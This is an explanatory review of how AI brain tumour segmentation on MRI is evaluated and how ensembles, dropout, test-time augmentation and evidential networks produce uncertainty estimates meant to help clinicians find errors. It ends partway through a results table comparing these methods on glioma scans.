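# Uncertainty and confidence scores in AI brain tumour segmentation on MRI: do they help clinicians catch errors?

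## What does AI tumour segmentation produce, and how does it go wrong?

Brain tumour segmentation means marking which parts of a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan show tumour. A scan is a three-dimensional block of small cubes called voxels, which measure one millimetre on each side in most research data. A segmentation labels each voxel as tumour or not tumour, or as one of several kinds of tumour tissue, and the labelled voxels appear as an outline. Doctors draw these outlines by hand, slice by slice, which is slow, and two doctors rarely draw the same one. Neural networks can now draw them automatically, and some also score how likely their labels are to be right, for each voxel, for the whole outline or for the tumour's volume. The score is meant to help a doctor who checks the outline find mistakes. Even a good score may not do this in practice, and few experiments have tested whether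 it does. The closest ones come from radiotherapy of the pelvis, not the brain.

### Scans, tumours and the people who need an outline

An MRI examination for a brain tumour usually includes four sequences, which are scanner settings that make different tissues bright. A T1-weighted image shows the anatomy. Staff take a second one after injecting gadolinium, a contrast agent that escapes from the blood where a tumour has made the vessels leaky, so active tumour appears bright, or "enhances". Water is bright on a T2-weighted image. The fourth sequence, FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery), darkens the free fluid in the brain's cavities, so swelling and infiltrated tissue stand out.

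Gliomas grow from the brain's supporting cells. *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (Correia de Verdier, Saluja and colleagues, 2024) reports that they make up about 80% of malignant tumours that start in the central nervous system. Glioblastoma, the deadliest, has no sharp edge. It typically shows a bright, irregular rim around a dark, dead centre, with a wide haze on FLAIR where swelling and scattered tumour cells mix. Meningiomas grow from the membranes that cover the brain and are mostly benign. They tend to be better defined, but a patient may have several, and about 72% of meningiomas have a "dural tail", a thin strip of thickened, enhancing membrane extending from the main mass.

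LaBella and colleagues (2023) point out in *The ASNR-MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* that radiation oncologists already draw outlines for every treatment plan, so an automatic outline is immediately useful to them. Radiologists could use one to measure growth between scans, and neurosurgeons to see how close a tumour lies to tissue they must spare. The effect of a mistake depends on the use. Tumour outside the outline may receive too little radiation, while a small, consistent overestimate matters little to a radiologist who is only measuring change between scans.

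BraTS is a yearly competition that began in 2012. Its organisers release scans with expert labels, then score entrants' programs on scans they have held back. Researchers in the field now commonly use its three nested regions to describe tumours.

| Region | What it contains | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | Active tumour | Bright on T1 after contrast |
| Tumour core | Enhancing tumour plus dead tissue and cysts; roughly what a surgeon removes | Bright areas plus dark areas on T1 after contrast |
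| Whole tumour | Tumour core plus swelling, infiltrating tumour and, after treatment, treatment effects | Core plus the surrounding bright area on FLAIR |

For patients who have had surgery the organisers add a fourth label, the resection cavity, for the hole that the surgeon leaves.

### From scan to mask

Most current systems are based on the U-Net, a network that condenses the scan into progressively coarser summaries and then expands them back to full size. Direct connections between the two halves preserve fine detail. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* (Dorfner, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how winning BraTS entries progressed from this design to nnU-Net, which configures its own preprocessing and training for each new dataset and is now the standard baseline. During training, the software compares the network's output with expert labels and adjusts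 the network's internal parameters to reduce the mismatch.

The BraTS 2025 runner-up, described in *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), segments a new scan from four aligned volumes of 240 × 240 × 155 voxels, nearly nine million voxels each. For every voxel and every region, the network computes a raw number z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5 and a z of 3 gives about 0.95. Because the regions overlap, each has its own probability, and one voxel can score high for all three tumour regions. To make the mask, the program assigns a voxel to every region for which its probability passes 0.5, then deletes isolated pieces of whole tumour or cavity smaller than 50 voxels.

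After those last steps, voxels with tumour probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are identical in the output, so a doctor looking at the outline cannot tell a near-guess from a clear case. The clean-up that removes specks would also remove a real lesion of 50 cubic millimetres or less. The discarded probabilities are the simplest available confidence score, but they can be poorly calibrated. For example, a network can assign 0.95 to a set of voxels of which far fewer than 95% are tumour.

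### Measuring the mistakes

The usual score is the Dice score, which measures how far two segmentations overlap. With A the voxels that the network marked and B the voxels that the expert marked,

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A ∩ B| counts the voxels in both. Suppose the expert marks 10,000 voxels (10 millilitres), the network marks 9,000, and 8,550 are in both. Dice is then 17,100 / 19,000 = 0.90. Now let the same patient have a second tumour of 100 voxels that the network misses altogether. The score becomes 17,100 / 19,100, still 0.895 or so. A second tumour may change the treatment, and the score has barely moved.

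For this reason, the BraTS organisers switched to lesion-wise scoring in 2023. In the example, the first tumour gets 0.90, the missed one gets 0, and the patient's score is the average, 0.45. An invented lesion also counts as 0. LaBella, Calabrese and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge*, note two drawbacks of this method. Tiny errors in tiny lesions can strongly affect the score, and it is not always clear where one lesion ends and the next begins.

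Dice also does not show where two outlines differ, so researchers report a boundary distance beside it. They measure the distance from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, then do the same in the opposite direction. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances. HD95 is their 95th percentile, used so that a few stray voxels do not determine the result.

The meningioma results show how a few bad failures can distort an average. The winning program's median Dice for enhancing tumour was 0.976 over 283 hidden test cases, close to perfect, but its mean was 0.899 because a minority of outlines were much worse than the rest. The best average HD95 for the same region was 23.9 mm, but a typical outline could be much closer than that, because the scoring gives any missed or invented lesion a distance of 374 mm. That penalty on about six lesions in a hundred would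 produce such an average even if every other outline were exact.

Tumours are harder to segment after treatment. On scans that Qu and colleagues kept out of training, the same network had a mean Dice for enhancing tumour of 0.85 on pre-treatment scans and 0.74 on post-treatment scans, and its scores varied much more between post-treatment cases. Performance can also fall when a hospital's scanners and settings differ from those used for the training data.

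### What the errors look like

Many errors are misplaced boundaries. Correia de Verdier and colleagues had radiologists correct automatic outlines of treated gliomas. One typical fault they list is that the network marks too little of an area when its signal is faint. In meningiomas, the network sometimes draws a thin rim of swelling around a small tumour that has none.

When the AI misses a lesion, there is no outline for the doctor to question. LaBella and colleagues found that the network they used for first-draft segmentations overlooked small meningiomas on the brain's outer surface, particularly in patients with more than one.

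The network also marks enhancing tumour where there is none, mostly because it mistakes something else that is bright after contrast for tumour. This can be a blood vessel, the choroid plexus (the tissue that produces the brain's fluid) or a venous sinus, a large vein within the membrane covering the brain. The venous sinuses also lie where meningiomas grow. LaBella and colleagues attribute human annotators' disagreement about the dural tail to normal membrane and its vessels, and a network trained on those annotators' labels is unlikely to do better there.

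Surgery and radiation lead to further errors. Some tissue, such as old blood, can be bright on T1 before contrast is given, and networks label it as enhancing tumour. The BraTS annotators therefore used a subtraction image (the scan after contrast minus the scan before), which leaves only the true enhancement. Networks also confuse the surgical cavity with dead tumour, or extend the cavity label into the brain's natural fluid spaces. Along the cavity wall, the BraTS protocol counts thick or nodular enhancement as tumour and thin linear enhancement as a normal effect of treatment, so whether a voxel there is an error depends partly on that convention.

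### The reference is uncertain too

All these scores treat the expert's outline as the truth, and experts' outlines differ. Their agreement is good before surgery but can be poor after treatment. In *ReMIND*, a database of brain operations, two neurosurgical fellows independently outlined five enhancing tumours and reached a Dice of 0.92 with each other. In *Post-operative glioblastoma multiforme segmentation with uncertainty estimation*, three annotators marked ten glioblastoma scans and agreed at a Dice of 0.72 for the whole tumour and only 0.58 for enhancing tissue.

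The same person may also outline the same tumour differently on a second attempt. In *Accurate MR Image Registration to Anatomical Reference Space for Diffuse Glioma*, the Dice score between one rater's repeated outlines of enhancing tumour was 0.87 before surgery and 0.48 after. Size explains part of the fall. The median glioblastoma in that study shrank from 29.6 ml to 0.8 ml, and a one-voxel error lowers Dice far more for a small target than for a large one. The typical distance between the two outlines grew only from 1.3 mm to 2.2 mm.

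Networks now match human raters about as well as the raters match each other. *Segmentation of pre- and posttreatment diffuse glioma tissue subregions including resection cavities* (Baig, Vidic and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean Dice of 0.78 between human raters on enhancing tissue and 0.81 for its network, a difference that could be due to chance. So some of what is counted as network error in tests is the kind of disagreement that also occurs between human raters. For the BraTS reference segmentations of treated gliomas, annotators corrected the fused output of five networks, and a neuroradiologist approved the result. Any mistake that both the annotators and the neuroradiologist overlooked remains in the reference.

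Researchers divide uncertainty in segmentation into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. Where swelling, scattered tumour cells and radiation damage look the same on every sequence, more training data will not separate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more examples of the right kind reduce it. For example, a network trained only on scans from before surgery has had no examples of surgical cavities to learn from, and one survey found that 98.3% of published glioma segmentation studies used preoperative scans. Both kinds often affect the same voxel, but the difference matters to someone checking an outline. High aleatoric uncertainty along a blurred edge may mean that several outlines are equally defensible and there is nothing to correct, whereas high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the network on that scan.

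### Which errors matter

A confidence score that predicts Dice may not be enough for clinicians, because Dice matched expert judgement only weakly in *Expert-centered Evaluation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Hoebel, Bridge and colleagues, 2023). Eight specialists in neuro-oncology, neuroradiology and radiation oncology graded 60 automatic outlines of the FLAIR abnormality in patients with glioblastoma who had already had surgery or a biopsy. Four of the eight graded each outline, from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (acceptable without changes). The average grade had a rank correlation of 0.23 with Dice and 0.51 with HD95, where 1 means two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The experts therefore seem to have reacted more to boundaries far out of place than to lost overlap.

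The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, although most of them largely repeated their own grade when they saw the same case again. The network's uncertainty was higher for the outlines on which the experts disagreed most. This is partly encouraging for confidence scores, since the same cases were hard for both, but it also means that a warning may send a doctor to places where a colleague would decide differently. The study was limited because the experts saw only the FLAIR sequence and the scans came from a test set of 11 patients.

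Radiotherapy outlines can be judged by the dose that reaches healthy organs, which is a firmer standard than opinion. Overlap predicts that dose badly in many cases, and an outline with high overlap can still be several millimetres out at the boundary. In *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, experts from twelve centres outlined the treatment target in two gliomas. Their median Dice against a consensus outline was 0.92, but the median HD95 was 5.4 mm in one patient and 6.5 mm in the other. A difference of that size could matter a great deal next to the optic nerve and hardly at all in other places.

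In *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*, Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues (2024) had a treatment plan computed for each of 54 altered outlines of brain tumours, and asked three radiation oncologists to judge by eye how each change affected the dose. A network trained to predict dose was faster and more accurate than they were. An extended survey by the same group, *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations* (Willmann, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the tumours were glioblastomas, in 14 patients. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists classed each of the 54 changes as better, worse or no change for the organs nearby. They called 46% of the harmless changes worse, and nobody called any change better, though four of the changes were. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from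 0.33 to 0.74 on a scale like the one above.

These experts erred towards caution, which in a clinic would mean spending time on corrections that don't help the patient. The survey covered only organs, so it leaves open the opposite and more dangerous mistake of accepting an outline that leaves tumour underdosed. Still, it suggests that an outline can be visibly wrong without consequence, and that clinicians have trouble knowing when without a dose calculation.

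A confidence score could help at three levels. It could mark the voxels that are probably wrong, so that a radiation oncologist knows which part of the boundary to redraw. It could flag the scans on which the segmentation has failed, helping a department that cannot check every outline closely to catch the few bad failures that cause the gap between median and mean. It could also put error bars on the tumour volume, which would help a radiologist who measures 28 millilitres in March and 31 in June judge whether the difference is growth or measurement error.

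## How do ensembles and repeated predictions yield an uncertainty estimate?

The simplest confidence score keeps the voxel probabilities that the software would otherwise discard after drawing the outline. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, a study of nnU-Net on brain tumours, take the confidence at a voxel to be the probability of whichever label the network chose:

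c = max(p, 1 − p),

where p is the probability that the voxel belongs to the region. The uncertainty is 1 − c. A voxel with p = 0.51 counts as tumour with a confidence of 0.51, and a voxel with p = 0.02 counts as healthy with a confidence of 0.98. This top-probability score costs nothing extra, because the network has already done the work. The trouble is that training tends to push p towards 0 or 1, whether or not the evidence in the image justifies it.

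### Why one network's probability runs to the extremes

Most segmentation networks learn by minimising the sum of two penalties, cross-entropy and a Dice loss. For a tumour voxel, the cross-entropy penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to tumour. Raising the network's raw output z from 3 (p = 0.95) to 6 cuts this penalty from 0.049 to 0.0025. The penalty never reaches zero, so enlarging z keeps lowering it even on voxels that the network already labels correctly.

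In principle, cross-entropy discourages overconfidence. If 70% of the voxels that look a certain way are tumour, and the network gives them all the same probability, the average penalty is lowest when that probability is 0.7. But a large network can fit the individual training labels instead of learning the 70% rate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports a small experiment with known true probabilities, in which wide networks trained on only 200 examples nearly memorised the data and became overconfident.

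The Dice loss has no such safeguard. It replaces the hard overlap with a version that uses probabilities,

D = 2 Σ pg / (Σ p + Σ g),

where g is 1 for a tumour voxel and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all voxels. Raising p at one voxel changes D by an amount proportional to g − D/2. Suppose voxels of a certain appearance are tumour in a fraction q of cases. On average, training then pushes p up when q is above D/2 and down when q is below it. At D = 0.9 the turning point is 0.45, so a voxel that is tumour half the time drifts towards 1 and one that is tumour 40% of the time drifts towards 0. Nothing holds p at q. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, expect the cross-entropy term to moderate this effect, but it does not remove it.

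Unfamiliar input causes a different problem, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrate with a sketch in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. A network learns a curve from examples in a limited range, and the curve continues beyond that range. If it is rising, the conversion to a probability yields a value close to 1 at a point unlike anything in the training data. Another network that fitted the same examples equally well might have a falling curve there and yield a value close to 0. Comparing the outputs of two or more networks can reveal this uncertainty, which a single network's output does not show.

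### Three ways to get several predictions

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, usually of the same design. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five by default. Each network starts from its own random parameters and receives the training examples in its own random order, which is enough to make the finished networks differ. To segment a new scan, the software runs all five and averages their probabilities at each voxel. It draws the outline from these averages and uses the spread of the five probabilities around each average as the uncertainty estimate.

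Most of the computation for an ensemble goes into training. Shet and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train one nnU-Net on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so they trained only three. Training five would have taken six days on one processor, or 29 hours on five. Once trained, the ensemble needs one pass per network for every scan.

Monte Carlo dropout makes several predictions with a single network. During training, dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Software normally disables dropout after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times, each time using a slightly different sub-network, and averaged the results. They proved that a network trained this way approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the models that could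 explain the training data, weighted by how well they explain it.

Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, applied the method to brain tumours. They ran 20 passes per patient, and each feature channel (one of the parallel maps the network computes internally) had a 20% chance of being switched off in each pass. They put the usual range in segmentation studies at 10 to 50 passes, although Lee, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Method to Minimize the Errors of AI*, used only 7. Wong and colleagues trained one of their two networks with dropout, but downloaded the other already trained and switched dropout on afterwards. The Bayesian argument does not cover dropout added after training, so the spread from the second network shows only how strongly a prediction depends on particular channels, which may still be useful to know.

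Dropout needs no extra training, but it can be slow to run. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that a five-network ensemble took roughly four times as long as one dropout model. That ratio depends on the number of passes, and with 20 passes dropout needs four times as many runs as the ensemble. The same paper notes that dropout maps tend to mark large areas as slightly uncertain instead of picking out the errors. One likely reason is that the sub-networks share the same trained parameters, so they differ less than separately trained networks do.

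Test-time augmentation keeps the network the same and changes the scan. The software makes several versions of the scan, such as mirrored, rotated or slightly brighter ones, and segments each. It then reverses any mirroring or rotation so the voxels line up again, and averages the results. None of these changes should affect which tissue is tumour, so where the segmentations differ, the prediction depends on something irrelevant. Mirroring a scan along its three axes in every combination gives eight versions. nnU-Net does this by default to improve its outlines, so anyone using that setting already computes the eight predictions and could also record how much they differ.

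| Method | What varies | Predictions per scan | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Nothing | 1 | One network | One pass |
| Deep ensemble | Starting parameters and order of the training data | Usually 3 to 10 | One full training per member | One pass per member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which parts of the network are off | Usually 10 to 50 | One network | One pass per sample |
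| Test-time augmentation | The scan | 8 with full mirroring | One network | One pass per version |

According to Barfoot and colleagues, the leading entries in QU-BraTS, a BraTS task that scored uncertainty maps, combined all three methods.

### From several predictions to one number

All three methods leave N probabilities, p₁ to p_N, for each voxel and region. The usual summaries rest on entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. In bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no label is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. With Σ now running over the N predictions, the formulas are:

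Mean probability: p̄ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

Predictive entropy: H_pred = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

Expected entropy: H_exp = (1/N) Σ [−pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ)]

Mutual information: MI = H_pred − H_exp

Variance between members: V = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the members' average predicted probabilities, and it measures the total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies, which is high when the individual predictions are uncertain. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between members. It is never negative, and it is zero when all members give the same probability.

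Variance splits in the same way. The label is either 1 or 0, so its total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

The first sum is the variance within the models and the second is the variance between them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that the entropy split and the variance split are the same identity under two ways of measuring distance.

Suppose two ensembles of five networks each make predictions for the same voxel. In ensemble A, four networks give 0.9 and one gives 0.1. In ensemble B, all five give 0.74.

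| | Ensemble A (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Ensemble B (0.74 five times) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Variance within models | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Variance between models | 0.102 | 0 |

Both ensembles label the voxel as tumour, and a map of predictive entropy would give it the same colour. Only the lower rows distinguish a voxel where one network disagrees with the other four from one where every network predicts tumour with modest confidence. A department that displays an "uncertainty map" therefore has to know which of these quantities the map shows.

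Mutual information and between-member variance usually rise and fall together, but they weight disagreement differently. Two members that predict tumour probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a variance of 0.0025, and so do two members that predict 0.01 and 0.11. The mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.037 bits for the second, about five times as much. Mutual information is therefore more sensitive than variance when all members predict a tumour probability near zero but one predicts a slightly higher value, which might matter for a small lesion that the outline omits.

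Published uncertainty values are hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. Some authors use natural logarithms, which makes every entropy about 0.69 times its value in bits. Lee and colleagues write their variance formulas as sums over the seven passes, without dividing by seven. These differences don't change the ranking of voxels within one study, but a threshold from one paper may not apply in another.

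### Why the members must differ

Five identical networks would have a mutual information of zero at every voxel, even where they are wrong. Disagreement can reveal a mistake only if some of the networks do not make it. If every network has learned to label the choroid plexus as enhancing tumour, the uncertainty map will be blank there.

A small ensemble can also miss disagreement by chance. Suppose one in ten of the networks a training recipe could produce would leave a certain voxel out of the tumour. An ensemble of five then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no such network, and an ensemble of three has a 73% chance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out more generally that five to ten members are a coarse sample, and that the estimate of disagreement is affected most.

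Changing the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, is the simplest way to make ensemble members differ. Every network can still learn from all the training patients. But disagreement among these networks reflects only chance events in training. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* separates this procedural part of the disagreement from a data part, which is how much the prediction would change with a different set of training patients.

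Training each network on different patients makes the networks differ more, but each one sees less of the data. In bagging, each model trains on a random sample drawn with repeats, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into five groups, or folds, and train five networks, each on four of the folds. Each network then trains on 80% of the patients, more than in bagging, and any two networks share three-quarters of their training patients.

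Ensemble members can also have different architectures, which may fail in different places but can differ in quality. The two networks that Wong and colleagues compared had mean Dice scores of 0.92 and 0.71 for enhancing tumour, and much of the disagreement in such a pair would come from the weaker network's errors.

Cross-validation is common in nnU-Net work, so many groups have a five-network ensemble without any extra training. This ensemble is hard to use for testing whether disagreement marks errors, because the test needs patients with expert labels, and each labelled patient was in the training set of four of the five networks. Those four networks' predictions will probably be closer to the expert labels, and to one another, than they would be on a new scan. Part of the remaining disagreement arises because the fifth network did not train on that patient.

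Shet and colleagues avoided this by training three networks with different seeds on one fixed split of the 1,351 labelled patients. None of the three trained on the 271 held-out patients, so their disagreement on those patients is representative of new scans from the same source. The drawbacks are that the networks lacked the variation that different training patients would have added, and that only a fifth of the cases were available for testing. They still used their five cross-validation networks to segment the challenge's validation scans, which is sound because none of the five had trained on those patients.

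### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Many papers call expected entropy the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and mutual information the epistemic part, but several recent papers argue that these names are unreliable. Wong and colleagues, for example, describe expected entropy as image ambiguity and mutual information as a gap in the model's knowledge. If the names were reliable, a radiation oncologist could use the two numbers to decide whether to accept a blurred edge or distrust the network.

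Mutual information only estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part that further training data is supposed to remove, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the estimate can be very poor. Five networks that saw no surgical cavities in training may all label a cavity as dead tumour, with almost no disagreement, although training on postoperative scans would change the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that mutual information can also be high when more ordinary training data would not help. It constructs a case with two explanations that such data can never tell apart, so mutual information stays at its maximum, yet a single observation of a different kind shows which explanation is right.

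The aleatoric part is not fixed either. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that additional measurements can shrink it. Swelling and infiltrating tumour that look identical on the four standard sequences might look different on another type of scan, so the ambiguity comes from those four sequences, not the tissue. Network design also affects aleatoric uncertainty. In the experiment with known probabilities, very small networks were more uncertain than they should have been, and more data did not help. By the usual definition, that excess would be aleatoric, but it disappeared when the researchers used a larger network.

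Researchers also disagree about what the greatest possible ignorance looks like. If half of the plausible models give a voxel a tumour probability of 0 and the other half give it 1, mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, it is only 0.28 bits. Wimmer and colleagues consider this backwards, because the even spread rules nothing out, while the split leaves only two candidates. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* uses the same example and concludes that it counts as maximal or minimal epistemic uncertainty depending on which published definition one adopts. Mutual information seems to me the more useful convention for checking an outline, since a voxel clearly needs review when half the models are certain it is tumour and half are certain it is healthy.

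A practical objection to splitting uncertainty into two parts is that the parts tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both parts for twelve methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

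Results from photographs with one label each may not carry over to tumour outlines. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested segmentation directly, using artificial 3D shapes, lung nodules on CT that four radiologists had each outlined, and street scenes. On the artificial shapes, the split worked as the theory predicts. On the lung nodules, the supposedly epistemic measures often also picked up the radiologists' disagreement, most of which lay along the nodule's border. On all three datasets, though, the epistemic measures were better than the others at recognising images unlike the training data.

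Test-time augmentation is an example of how loosely the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have been used. Two widely cited papers presented it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and a third as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but none tested the claim. In the experiments of Kahl and colleagues, it behaved much like an ensemble, which supports the epistemic reading. It is safest to take the formulas literally. Mutual information measures how much these particular predictions differ, and whether that difference marks errors needs to be tested on brain tumour scans.

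### Sampling whole outlines

An entropy map treats each voxel separately, so it loses information about which voxels belong together. For example, a faint patch of 100 voxels, each with a tumour probability of 0.5, may be a small second lesion that an expert would include or leave out as a whole. Or each voxel may be uncertain independently of its neighbours. The map is the same in both cases, but the patch adds either 0 or 100 voxels to the tumour in the first case and about 50, give or take 5, in the second.

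Some networks therefore learn to produce complete alternative outlines. The Probabilistic U-Net adds a small set of random numbers to the input of its last layers. Each draw of those numbers affects every voxel, so it gives one coherent outline. PHiSeg does the same with random numbers at several levels of detail, from the overall shape down to the edge. A stochastic segmentation network predicts the average value of z for each voxel and how the values vary together, then draws whole maps of z from that distribution. A full table of how nine million voxels vary with one another would have about 80 trillion entries, so the network predicts a compressed version.

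An ensemble also yields complete outlines, but only one per member, and they differ because of randomness in training. A sampling network can produce any number of outlines, and it learns from the labels how they tend to vary. Kahl and colleagues showed the benefit on street scenes after randomly swapping the labels of whole classes, such as cars, a third of the time. The stochastic segmentation network, a sampling network, marked entire objects as uncertain, whereas the other methods placed most of the uncertainty at the borders. Of the five methods tested, it also best reproduced the variation among labels on every real dataset.

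However, the same network did poorly at identifying the images on which segmentation had failed. Stochastic segmentation networks also make the naming more confusing. Kahl and colleagues had to swap the usual labels for them, using mutual information for the aleatoric part and expected entropy for the epistemic part, because the random draws in these networks represent ambiguity in the image, not differences between models.

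BraTS supplies only one approved segmentation per scan, so a sampling network trained on it can learn how labels vary between scans that look alike, but it has no examples of radiologists outlining the same tumour differently. All the methods described so far need repeated draws or runs. Evidential deep learning tries to avoid this repetition by training one network to output the spread of probabilities directly.

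## How can a network learn to output its own confidence?

A network that outputs its own confidence in one pass is hard to train because nobody can supply the correct confidence values. Tumour labels can teach it that a voxel's tumour probability is 0.7, but not how far to trust that estimate. *QU-BraTS* (Mehta, Filos and colleagues, 2021), which describes the BraTS challenge's uncertainty task, points out that BraTS provides expert tumour labels but no reference labels for uncertainty.

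Researchers have tried two ways around this. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a distribution over the tumour probability, and a penalty during training controls the distribution's width. The other approach uses the places where the network's label disagrees with the expert's, which can be identified from the training data.

### Two evidence values and a Beta distribution

At each voxel, an evidential network outputs two numbers that cannot be negative: e₀, the evidence for healthy tissue, and e₁, the evidence for tumour. The final step of the network, a function called ReLU, turns any negative output into zero. Adding one to each number gives the parameters of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the tumour probability is:

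α₀ = e₀ + 1 and α₁ = e₁ + 1, with S = α₀ + α₁

Mean: p̂ = α₁ / S

Variance: V = α₀α₁ / (S²(S + 1))

The evidence values behave like votes, and each parameter is one more than its vote count. With no votes, both parameters are 1 and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Suppose one voxel has 1 vote for healthy tissue and 9 for tumour, giving the parameters (2, 10), and another has 19 and 99, giving (20, 100). The mean tumour probability is 0.83 for both, so the network labels both as tumour. The standard deviation is 0.10 for the first voxel and 0.03 for the second. The middle 95% of the first curve runs from 0.59 to 0.98, and that of the second from 0.76 to 0.89. An entropy map calculated from the means would not show this difference in width, because both voxels would have the same value, 0.65 bits.

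### What the training rewards

An expert label cannot determine this width directly. If both voxels are tumour, the simplest penalty, −ln p̂, is 0.18 for each. Evidential methods usually average a penalty over the whole Beta distribution instead. With cross-entropy as the penalty, the average for a tumour voxel is 0.191 with parameters (2, 10) and 0.183 with (20, 100). For a healthy voxel, the averages are 2.02 and 1.81. The narrower curve has the lower penalty whichever label is correct, so training on this penalty alone would keep increasing the evidence.

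Li, Nan and colleagues (2022), in *Region-based evidential deep learning to quantify uncertainty and improve robustness*, applied the same averaging to the Dice loss. With g again standing for the expert's label, their loss for one class is

L_Dice = 1 − 2 Σ g p̂ / Σ (g + p̂² + V).

The variance V is in the denominator, so a wider curve increases the loss. The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. Li and colleagues proved that the loss falls when a voxel gains evidence for the correct class or loses evidence for the wrong one.

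A second term restrains the evidence. It ignores the evidence for the correct class, by setting that parameter to 1, and measures how far the remaining curve is from a flat one. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. With two classes and a wrong-class parameter a, it simplifies to

L_KL = ln a − 1 + 1/a,

which is zero when there is no evidence for the wrong class.

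| | Parameters (2, 10) | Parameters (20, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if the expert marked tumour | 0.19 | 2.05 |
| Penalty if the expert marked healthy tissue | 1.40 | 3.62 |

As intended, a confident error gets the largest penalty. But the second voxel gets a penalty of 2.05 even when its label is correct, because it still has 19 votes for healthy tissue. The term therefore also discourages a network from collecting a lot of evidence that a voxel is ambiguous.

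The total loss is L_Dice + λ L_KL, with L_KL averaged over all voxels. Li and colleagues increased the weight λ during training as 0.1 × min(1, n/100)², where n is the number of passes through the training data. λ is 0.001 at pass 10, 0.025 at pass 50 and 0.1 from pass 100 until training ends at pass 200. If the penalty were at full strength from the start, it could flatten the curves before the network has learned what a tumour looks like. Li and colleagues also squared the parameters, using α = (e + 1)², so the network could reach high values more easily. Evidence of 1 and 9 then gives parameters of 4 and 100 and a mean of 0.96, so evidence values from different studies are not comparable.

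*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that learning can also freeze on examples with zero evidence. If both raw outputs at a voxel are negative, ReLU turns them into zeros. A small change to the network leaves them at zero, so the network learns almost nothing from that voxel. In a tumour scan, these could be the voxels the network has learned least about.

### How evidential segmentation performed on gliomas

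Li and colleagues built their model on nnU-Net and used the 369 labelled patients of BraTS 2020, keeping 74 for testing. They compared it with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout over ten passes. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better. Error overlap is similar to a Dice score between the uncertainty map and the map of actual mistakes, so higher is better. The team also blurred the test scans, and separately distorted their contrast, to imitate poor image quality.

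| Method | Dice | Calibration error | Error overlap | Error overlap, blurred scans | Error overlap, distorted contrast | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.807 | 0.010 | 0.409 | 0.408 | 0.388 | 6.9 |
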